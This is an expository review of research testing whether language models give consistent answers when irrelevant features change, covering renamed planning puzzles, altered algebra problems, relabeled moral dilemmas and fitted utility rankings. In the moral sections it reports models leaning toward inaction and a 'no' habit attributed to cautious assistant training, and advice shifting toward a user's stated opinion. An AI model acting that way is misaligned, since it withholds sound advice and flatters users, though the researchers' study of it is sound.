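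The best evidence on newer models comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, from eight kinds of puzzle, and replaced every name with a random string.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
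| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Recalling known solutions explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on puzzles with random names. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight puzzles despite the new names. On those four, random names reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97, a loss of 7%. On the four it never recognized, the number fell from 141 to 134, a loss of 5%. The names still affected how much reasoning the model used, since it wrote much more when they were random.

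### Algebra with extra symbols

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) applies the same idea to university mathematics. It starts with 100 problems, such as integrals and limits, and expands them to 35,368 by adding letters, adding numbers or inserting complicated expressions that equal 1. For example, the integral of x²eˣ becomes the integral of x²eᶠˣ, where F is a constant. The method is the same, but the answer changes and takes more steps. Inserting an expression that equals 1, such as sin²(Ax) + cos²(Ax), leaves the answer unchanged.

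| System | Original problems | Problems with expressions equal to 1 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, using code | 76% | 15.1% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 39.2% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| o4-mini, no code | 95% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no code | 95% | 84.7% | 78.5% |
| SymPy (algebra program) | 100% | 21.9% | 39.2% |

GPT-4o's drop of 60.9 points is the largest in the current version. In an earlier version with 17,092 problems, some drops reached 70%, according to a summary by the Ramanujan Machine project. Shalyt and colleagues had checked that the models could simplify each inserted expression on its own, and they take the large drops as a sign that models rely on memorized patterns. They also suggest that the three strongest models, which kept more than 80% of their original accuracy, may have made a leap in how well they generalize.

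The last row of the table makes memorization a much less certain explanation. SymPy is a conventional program that applies algebraic rules written by programmers, and it lost 78 points on the expressions equal to 1. Its perfect score on the originals is partly due to selection, because the researchers used algebra software to check those problems. Even so, a system built from explicit rules can fail most of these altered problems because the expressions become too complicated for it, and a language model may fail for the same reason.

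### Where the gap stands in late 2026

By 2024, the strongest models already did about as well on school problems when the names and numbers changed. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points. These problems can't reveal much about newer models, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to drop.

Scores on hard benchmarks have been nearing the maximum as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" The best score had been about 5% in July 2025. So when a current model gets a reordered school problem wrong, the reason is probably not that it can't do mathematics. But a high score on problems with standard wording doesn't show that a model can handle unusual wording.

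*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) tested this with 13 changes to problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and by 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two open models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell to 0% on some tasks that scrambled the text or encoded it visually, though scrambled text tests decoding as well as mathematics. All the models did fairly well when only the words were replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 had handled truly irrelevant clauses in school problems, so its weakness seems to depend on the kind of change.

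Smaller models still fail some variants of problems they have clearly mastered in one form. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (November 2026) starts with problems that a model always solves and applies changes such as new names, rephrasing, typing errors and distracting details. It calls a success "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 points under any of the changes. Some successes of small models and of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, count as spurious by this standard. The label is harsh, since it uses the worst result from several kinds of change. One of these changes adds a contradiction that makes "no solution" the right answer, so it is a control item rather than an invariance test.

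The strongest models may have improved because companies trained them on altered problems. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, and the companies don't publish enough about their training data to rule this out. But early attempts to fix the problem with such training worked poorly. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra relevant clause, it got slightly better at new problems of that kind and worse at problems with two extra clauses.

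Training models to reason at length is a better-supported explanation. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, and R1 kept 83% of its original accuracy on ASyMOB while V3 kept 58%. Corrêa and colleagues also credit reasoning training for the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. That training may have included renamed puzzles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have memorized the solutions to newly generated tasks with random names. If practice on similar puzzles helped, the model must have learned something that carries over to names it has never seen.

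## Moral judgments: reordering, relabeling and retelling a case

Moral dilemmas, unlike word problems, rarely have an answer that everyone accepts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. Most compared the models' verdicts with supposedly correct ones, even though reasonable people disagree about many such cases. Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model's judgments are reasonable and consistent. Symmetry tests measure consistency, but using them here requires some reason to think that moral judgments have symmetries.

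### Like cases, like verdicts

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known reason in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and other books. He held that moral judgments are *universalizable*, meaning that anyone who judges an act wrong must also judge wrong every act that is like it in all relevant respects. In one of his examples, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says he ought to have A imprisoned for not paying, he must accept that C ought to have him imprisoned too, unless he can point to a relevant difference between the two debts. B can't cite the fact that he is the second debtor, because universal principles can't be about particular people.

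If Hare is right, a moral verdict should stay the same after any change to the case that leaves its morally relevant features alone. His principle doesn't specify which features are relevant, and philosophers disagree about which ones are.

*Particularists* such as Jonathan Dancy hold that a feature can count in favor of an act in one case and not in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back, but it may not be one if I learn that you stole the book from a library. A particularist can agree that two identical cases deserve the same verdict, and so can accept a test that only reorders the facts. A test that replaces one supposedly trivial detail with another is riskier, because on their view nobody can list in advance which details are trivial.

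Special duties cause a different problem. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas such as one in which a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation changed the hostages to "your family", while others spelled out the good that breaking the moral rule would do or vividly described the victims' suffering. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5–15 percentage points. People in a small survey did too, with the largest shift (12 points) when the victims were close to them.

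Universalizability doesn't settle whether this is a mistake, because "Everyone may do more for their own family than for strangers" is as universal as "Everyone must treat all people alike". Demir and colleagues used the label "agnostic" for disputed pairs of prompts, and it would fit these dilemmas well.

Philosophers also disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. In an example by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the two equally bad, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. Others, such as Philippa Foot, have argued that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. A tester who expects the same verdict on an act and an omission with the same result sides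 with Rachels.

Changing the label on an option is much safer, because hardly any moral theory cares whether a choice is called "Case 1" or "(A)".

### "Case 1" or "(A)"

In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues asked members of the public whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. Kazuhiro Takemoto later gave similar dilemmas to language models and reported that most of them, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. In a typical item, Case 1 kills three pedestrians and spares three passengers, and Case 2 does the reverse. The model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

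Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 7B and got almost the same results. When they renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) in almost every valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

The explanation was an imbalance in the items. When a dilemma set men against women, saving the men was Case 1 in 6,249 of 8,375 items (75%). A model whose choices didn't depend on the content of the dilemmas would therefore seem to prefer men if it always chose Case 1, and women if it always chose Case 2. Most of the other comparisons were just as unbalanced, and in the items about passengers and pedestrians, each side always had the same label.

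Oh and Demberg generated new items in which each side was equally likely to come first. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, now chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time and showed hardly any preference between the sides on most questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had some clear preferences, though many differed from those Takemoto reported.

With the balanced items, Oh and Demberg tested whether four models kept their answers under 15 changes to the prompt. These are some of the results:

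| Model | Changed answers after renaming to (A)/(B) | Changed answers after swapping the contents | Same answer to all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 19.3% | 12.6% |

Swapping the contents changes which dilemma comes first and which one is called Case 1. Another version changed only the labels, so that the first dilemma was called Case 2. Mistral changed 10% of its answers in that version, compared with 78% when the contents were swapped. Oh and Demberg conclude that Mistral prefers a particular label, but the results fit a preference for a position much better, because a model that preferred a label would have changed its answers in both versions.

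The models ran at temperature 0.6, and the paper gives no noise floor, but we can make a rough estimate for Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing the separator between the instructions and the cases with two vertical bars changed 10.9% of its answers. Since a flip rate can't be lower on average than the average noise floor of the two versions, that average was at most 10.9%. The 19–20% for renaming and swapping is therefore probably more than noise, though perhaps half of it is noise.

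Noise also makes the last column look worse than it is. If a model's answer differed from its original answer on a random 11% of occasions, all 15 later answers would match the original only about 17% of the time. The 12.6% for Llama 3.1 70B is not far below that. (Real noise tends to be concentrated in a few hard dilemmas, which would raise the 17%.)

Oh and Demberg also picked out about 1,000 dilemmas for each comparison in which the two groups differed in only one way. Here they compared three answers: one to the original, one after the contents were swapped and one after they were swapped and relabeled (A) and (B). A model that tossed a coin each time would give three matching answers a quarter of the time, so it would count as inconsistent on 75% of the dilemmas. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

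| Choice | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 4.3% |
| More people or fewer | 16.2% |
| Higher or lower social status | 38.7% |
| Young or old | 72.5% |
| Men or women | 76.4% |
| Fit or less fit | 78.2% |

The model was nearly always consistent when choosing between humans and pets, but on age, sex and fitness it was about as consistent as random answers would be. Oh and Demberg take the overall inconsistency as a sign that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. But the results in the table could equally come from a model that ranks humans above pets and gives no weight to a person's sex. A person with those views who had to answer in one word whether to save a man or a woman might well choose at random.

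That reading doesn't explain all the results. When the first option was called Case 2, even the answers about humans and pets were inconsistent 54% of the time. The strange numbering may have confused the model, but its preference for humans didn't hold under every harmless change.

As a control, Oh and Demberg wrote items in which the same group of people was killed in one case and spared in the other. The models were highly accurate on these items across the different prompts, so they could usually follow the instructions when the choice was easy.

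### Retelling a quarrel

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on more ordinary questions than whom a car with no brakes should hit. It used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information.

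Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models judged the rewritten posts. Three rewrites were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two were point-of-view changes, which retold the story in more neutral language, one in the first person and one in the third. The other six added a sentence meant to influence the verdict, such as a claim that the narrator's friends all agreed with them.

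| Model | Reported noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits changed verdicts about as often as random variation does, but they measure the two rates differently. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original did not all give the same verdict. Their flip rate is the share on which a single verdict on the rewrite differed from the most common of those three.

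If a model gives an unusual verdict with a small probability q, at least one of three runs will be unusual with probability about 3q, but a single new run will be unusual with probability only q. If the model is evenly split between two verdicts, three runs will disagree 75% of the time, and a new run will differ from their majority verdict 50% of the time. The right baseline is therefore between one-third and two-thirds of the reported floor, or about 3–6% for the four models together. The surface edits probably did change a few verdicts, most clearly for GPT-4.1, whose 7.3% is well above even its reported floor. The correction also makes the effect of the point-of-view changes look larger.

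Rewriting a post was much more likely to change a model's verdict if the model gave varied verdicts on that post when asked repeatedly. Verdicts that blamed no one changed most often, and those that blamed the other party changed least often.

We'd expect this pattern from a model that weighs the reasons on each side and then has to give a verdict. A small effect from the wording would be enough to change the verdict in a close case but not in a clear one. Sums have no close cases, because each has only one right answer. A flip on a moral dilemma is therefore weaker evidence that the model has learned a table of cases than a persistent flip on a sum, unless the dilemma is otherwise a clear case for the model.

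### Is point of view irrelevant?

On Hare's view, an act deserves the same verdict whether the person who did it describes it in the first person or someone else describes it in the third. Point of view therefore seems to be an ideal symmetry, so a flip rate of 24.3% looks serious.

However, the rewrites changed much more than the point of view. The forum posts were already in the first person, and the first-person rewrite kept the "I" but removed the forum's slang and references to Reddit. The models also received a different prompt with different names for the verdicts. That version changed 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person", changed 27.3%. At face value, switching from "I" to "the main person" accounts for only about 6 percentage points, and the other changes account for the rest.

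Some of those other changes plausibly matter. One post included the question "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?", where "AITA" is short for "Am I the asshole". The rewrite used "Am I at fault" instead. A person can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole, so a careful judge might answer no to the original question and yes to the rewrite.

Someone describing their own quarrel also has a reason to leave things out, and a reader may allow for that. A neutral third-person account sounds as if the writer has heard both sides. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may subtly change how intentional an act seems or how close the people are. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

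A tester could isolate point of view by changing only the pronouns and keeping the prompt, the available verdicts and the rest of the wording fixed. The tester could also state in both versions that the account is complete and that both parties accept it. A change in verdict would then be much harder to defend.

The added sentences raise a similar question. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. The events were the same, but the man now seemed less willing to consider that he might have been overbearing. People might well react the same way, and it is hard to say they would be wrong.

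### The same post in another format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compared three formats for asking the question. In the first, the model gave its verdict and then an explanation. In the second, it gave the explanation first. In the third, it received its instructions in the system prompt, which is separate from the user's message. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts matched across formats only 67.6% of the time.

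That figure can't be compared directly with the 24.3% for point of view. The researchers sampled each of four verdicts equally, so the sample had a far larger share of fragile cases than the full set, where over half of the verdicts blamed the other party. Agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.

Asking for the explanation first lets the model reason before giving a verdict, so a different verdict might be an improvement. Moving the instructions should make no difference, but on 100 unaltered posts it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical, but their published prompts define the verdicts in slightly different words, which might account for some of the changes.

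The largest difference came when the models received only the post, with no instructions. They blamed the narrator alone in 9% of replies, compared with 38% when asked for a verdict first, and often just gave advice. GPT-4.1-mini sorted these replies into the five verdicts, but it agreed with two human annotators only 48% and 56% of the time. Some of the flips in this format are therefore probably grading errors, although a drop from 38% to 9% is too large to dismiss. The models may also have shifted from judging to advising without judging the narrator differently.

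Long reasoning did not clearly help here, although it helped a lot with renamed puzzles. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same 1,200 posts. This may be because extra steps in a close moral case turn up more considerations on both sides, rather than leading toward one answer as they do in a puzzle.

### Arguments in a different order

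The newest large test, by Tennant and colleagues, is the source of the analogy with 3+1 and 1+3. They ran 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, based on 200 dilemmas. Half the dilemmas were about everyday life and half were about choices an AI agent might face. In one dilemma, the user needs supplies for a charity event and can afford only cheap goods made in sweatshops.

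Each dilemma had one argument for the proposed action and one against. The researchers varied which came first and whether the user gave both in one message or in two, with a reply from the model in between. They also varied whether the user stated an opinion and whether a new remark came up later. At the end, the user asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the model's advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

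Changing the order of the arguments reversed the advice in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the arguments between two messages reversed it in 10–24%. When the user's opinion came first, the ratings of three of the models moved toward it by 0.04–0.13 points on average, while Claude's showed no significant shift. A cheerful remark about the weather had almost no effect on any model's average rating.

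As a control, the researchers also had the user mention a new fact that did matter, such as a deadline or a physical obstacle. On the everyday dilemmas, this moved the advice by up to 0.66 points in the expected direction. Claude's advice changed least. One user, who was considering exposing a resort's abuses, said that armed guards would search everyone's devices before letting them leave. Claude told the user to stay safe, but pointed out that they could still report everything from memory once they were home, and that they had given another reason to do nothing in each new message.

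The order of the two arguments had no significant effect on any model's average rating when both were in the same message, but all four models gave more weight to the later argument when they were in separate messages.

The assumption that the order of the arguments shouldn't matter is much more convincing when they all appear in one message. If a user raises an objection after seeing the model's first piece of advice, the objection may be reasonable evidence of what is bothering them. Tennant and colleagues note that the order of arguments in a longer conversation could be an implicit sign of the user's own view. The conversations also differ in content, because by the time the model gives its final advice, each one includes its reply to whichever argument came first.

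### What one seed leaves open

Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, at temperature 0 and with one fixed *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. They say cost kept them from using more seeds, and they acknowledge that some randomness remains at temperature 0.

So nobody measured a noise floor for the 13–22%. The floor would be 18% for a model that gave the same advice nine times out of ten. The real floor at temperature 0 is probably lower. The judge also adds some noise, since its ratings exactly matched human raters' in 86% of a sample.

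Noise can't explain the whole result, because it would favor neither argument, and across separate messages every model showed a highly significant lean toward the later one. Within a single message there was no such lean on average, so we can't tell whether the reversals there were noise or real order effects that differed in direction between dilemmas. A single run also can't show which reversals would happen again. Repeating even a few hundred of the conversations five times each would answer much of this. Sauter and Schirmer asked about each of their dilemmas 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options, and compared the resulting probabilities.

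The result for irrelevant remarks, by contrast, may understate their effect. Tennant and colleagues compared average ratings and did not report how many individual verdicts the remark about the weather reversed. If it had made the advice more favorable in some dilemmas and less favorable in others, the average could have stayed the same. Such a remark is also easy to ignore because it has nothing to do with the dilemma.

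The paper counts an average difference of up to 0.20 points as negligible. By that standard, the shift of up to 0.13 points toward the user's opinion is also negligible, yet the paper treats it as a serious failure. The remark's largest effect was only 0.027 points, so the two results do differ, but calling one robust and the other a failure depends partly on the choice of standard. On single dilemmas, the user's opinion was accompanied by shifts of up to 1.5 points.

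The size of the average shifts also fits the idea that these are close cases. If the ratings start near zero, a small shift can reverse the advice in many dilemmas, and Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Their analogy with 3+1 and 1+3 works best when the advice reverses on a dilemma that the model had rated near −1 or 1.

### Saying no and doing nothing

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 realistic moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and compared the answers with those of 285 people. Dolan (2025) describes the study in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that the logically equivalent answer was "yes".

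These two tendencies are easy to confuse. Suppose one user asks, "Should I report my colleague?" and another asks, "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" A model that always says "no" advises the first user to keep quiet and the second to report. A model that always favors inaction says "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, advising both to keep quiet.

Only the always-no model fails a symmetry test. Its advice depends on the grammar of the question, which no serious moral theory treats as relevant. Whether the other model is biased depends on who is right in the dispute between Rachels and Foot. Cheung and colleagues found that it leaned toward inaction more than people do, but people could be wrong.

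The results held up in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third with stories from "Am I the Asshole?" People showed no yes–no bias in any of these experiments, so the questions can't have been very misleading.

In a final experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only learned to predict text, one further trained as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, which researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the two biases strongly. If the biases came from cases the model had stored while training on internet text, the first version should have shown them as well. It seems more likely that training the model to be a cautious assistant taught it a general habit of saying "no", which would be a kind of rule, but not a moral one.

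### Good answers and good reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that had memorized the right verdict on every published dilemma would perform well on those dilemmas without being competent, much as a complete addition table gives every sum correctly without applying a rule.

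A good explanation of a moral verdict doesn't show that the model is applying a rule. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reexamines MoReBench, the benchmark from which Tennant and colleagues took their dilemmas, and attributes part of the benchmark's pessimistic result to how its scoring criteria were written. It concludes that current models can identify the moral considerations in a structured dilemma and weigh them reasonably, but adds that a model could do this well and still be swayed by irrelevant framing in messier situations. Tennant and colleagues make the related point that if a model can write a plausible defense of either verdict, reading one defense doesn't reveal whether the model would have defended the opposite verdict for a different user.

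Haas and colleagues therefore want tests designed to expose a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told the UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication, that models have read most of the moral test questions experts have written, along with the commentary on them, so new questions have to be unfamiliar. One example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

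The tests should also vary both relevant and irrelevant features of the same case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when that detail is added. It should not change its verdict if only the day of the week changes. Testers should vary the format of the question too, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

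This pairs a control item with an invariance test, but someone still has to decide which changes matter. Days of the week are a safe choice, but almost any model could ignore them. Changes such as turning a stranger into a brother or an act into an omission reveal more, but people disagree about whether they matter.

Haas and colleagues call part of this difficulty the problem of pluralism, because moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. For example, if a tester moves a story about leaving no tip from New York to Tokyo, the tipping norm changes too, so a model that changes its verdict is probably right.

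## Preferences: swapping the options and checking the ranking

People disagree about moral cases, but most think that some verdicts are better than others. Many preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a pet parrot, are neither correct nor incorrect, so a tester can only check whether a model's choices are consistent with each other.

### What it takes for choices to fit together

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions behind the standard theory of choice by how hard they are to reject, with invariance at the top. They see more room to question transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

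In a symmetry test, a model's preference should stay the same however the tester describes the options, orders them or asks about them. Its preferences also shouldn't form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The usual argument against cycles is the "money pump". Someone with a cycle might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with but less money.

People often fail the first requirement. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programs to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72% chose the certain program. Another 155 students read about the same two programs in terms of deaths, and only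 22% chose the one in which 400 people would certainly die. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other description.

The incomplete wording of "200 people will be saved" may explain part of the shift. A medical example avoids this problem by giving full figures for two lung cancer treatments, surgery and radiation therapy. One group read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery, and another read that 10 of 100 die. Nobody dies during radiation therapy. The share of people who chose radiation was 18% in the group given survival figures and 44% in the group given death figures. Experienced physicians were affected as much as patients.

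### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

People also state different preferences when they choose between two options and when they put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets in which one had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give an example from that study:

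- **Safer bet:** a 97% chance to win $4, otherwise lose $1.
- **Bigger prize:** a 31% chance to win $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

On average, the first bet pays $3.85 and the second about $3.93. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, usually by too little, whereas a choice has no such natural starting point. They later found the same reversals in Las Vegas.

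Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded one student who repeated the task three times. Each time, he chose the safer of two bets and bid 400 points for it, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier one. His choices and his bids therefore ranked the bets in opposite orders all three times. If he bought the riskier bet for 500 points, traded it for the safer one he preferred and sold that for 400, he would lose 100 points and have no bet.

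### When a flip means very little

A model that picks the kayak on Monday and the parrot on Tuesday may have about equal preferences for them. The switch isn't necessarily an error, unlike two different answers to 27+35, at least one of which must be wrong.

Economists and psychologists describe this with a *random-utility model*. Each option has a fixed utility, a number for how much the chooser values it. Each time the question comes up, random noise is added to each utility, and the chooser picks the option with the higher total. The table shows how often such a chooser disagrees with itself, calculated with the noise-floor formula from earlier. The first column gives the gap between the two utilities, in standard deviations of the noise in that gap.

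| Gap in utility | Picks the better option | Two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.13 | 55% | 49.5% |
| 0.67 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 18% |
| 2.33 | 99% | 2% |

If a chooser picks one option 55% of the time and the other 45%, its two answers will differ in 49.5% of repeated pairs, close to the 50% expected from a fair coin. The chooser is still coherent, because its utilities never change.

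Noise also produces cycles. Suppose a chooser picks A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. All three figures fit the ranking A, B, C. But if the tester asks each question once, the answers form a cycle about 24% of the time, compared with 25% if each answer were chosen by coin toss. The tester has to estimate the probabilities before looking for cycles.

Sometimes a preference is plainly a mistake, though. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people made two choices between gambles, and 73% picked a combination that gave a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. They could have had a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations side by side, all 86 people asked chose the better one. Items like this let a tester score preferences almost as if they had correct answers.

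### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, looking for a single ranking behind each model's choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had the models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and averaged the results.

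They then fitted a random-utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability, as in the first two columns of the table above.

The fitted utilities of larger models were better at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or renamed the options.

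The best argument for taking these results seriously is that the model made each choice with no record of the others, so nothing in the procedure forced thousands of answers to agree on one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

The outcomes range widely, so a model that could only tell gifts from disasters would already avoid many cycles. But the procedure selected pairs that looked close, so the model can't have relied on easy comparisons alone.

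Averaging over the two orders is a bigger issue, because it hides any position bias. Mazeika and colleagues defend it with an example. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. But it always took $10,000 over the car, and always took the car over $1,000. They argue that the model has learned to express indifference by always picking "A". In support, they show that the utilities predict choices much better when fitted to averages over both orders.

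A simpler explanation is that the model has a constant, slight bias toward "A", which determines its answer only when the options are nearly equal. That would produce the same answers about the car, and averaging would help for the same reason. Either way, a flip between $3,000 and a car doesn't show that the model lacks preferences. But the bias has to be weak. Llama 2 7B chose "(B)" in nearly every moral dilemma, so averaging its answers would have left little to fit.

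### "No preference"

In the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale forced it to favor one country in each comparison, and a hierarchy of countries appeared, much as in the original study. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose it every time.

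Khan and colleagues argue that answers like these are largely products of the question format. They also found that, in five models, reversing the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Since such small changes can have effects this large, a single format is a poor basis for claims about what a model values.

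The two findings about lives are compatible. A model could lean slightly toward one country, show this when it has to choose, and say "No preference" when that option is available. Training to give the polite answer could also hide a real lean, which is closer to what Mazeika and colleagues think. They note that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked outright.

A slight lean toward one country can produce the ten-to-one figure if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), where b₁ and b₂ are their values of b. If multiplying the number of lives by ten moves the model only from 50% to 55%, then a country it favors by 55 to 45 when the numbers are equal gets an exchange rate of ten to one.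 A tester could check this by offering "No preference" in a choice between one life in Japan and nine in the United States. Choosing that option would hardly be a better result, since the model would be ignoring eight lives.

Newer models give similar results in the original format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. But the paper reports that the preferences failed to work as incentives, which it calls a "utility-behavior gap".

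### Improving one of the options

A model's choices among a fixed set of options can fit one ranking without showing how it would choose if an option changed. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 outcomes from the 2025 study, each in seven versions from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the alternative. If it doesn't, but does prefer the improved version to the original, its preferences form a cycle.

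When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A set of seven versions passed only if the model chose each better version at least as often as every worse one. On average, 59.5% of the sets passed.

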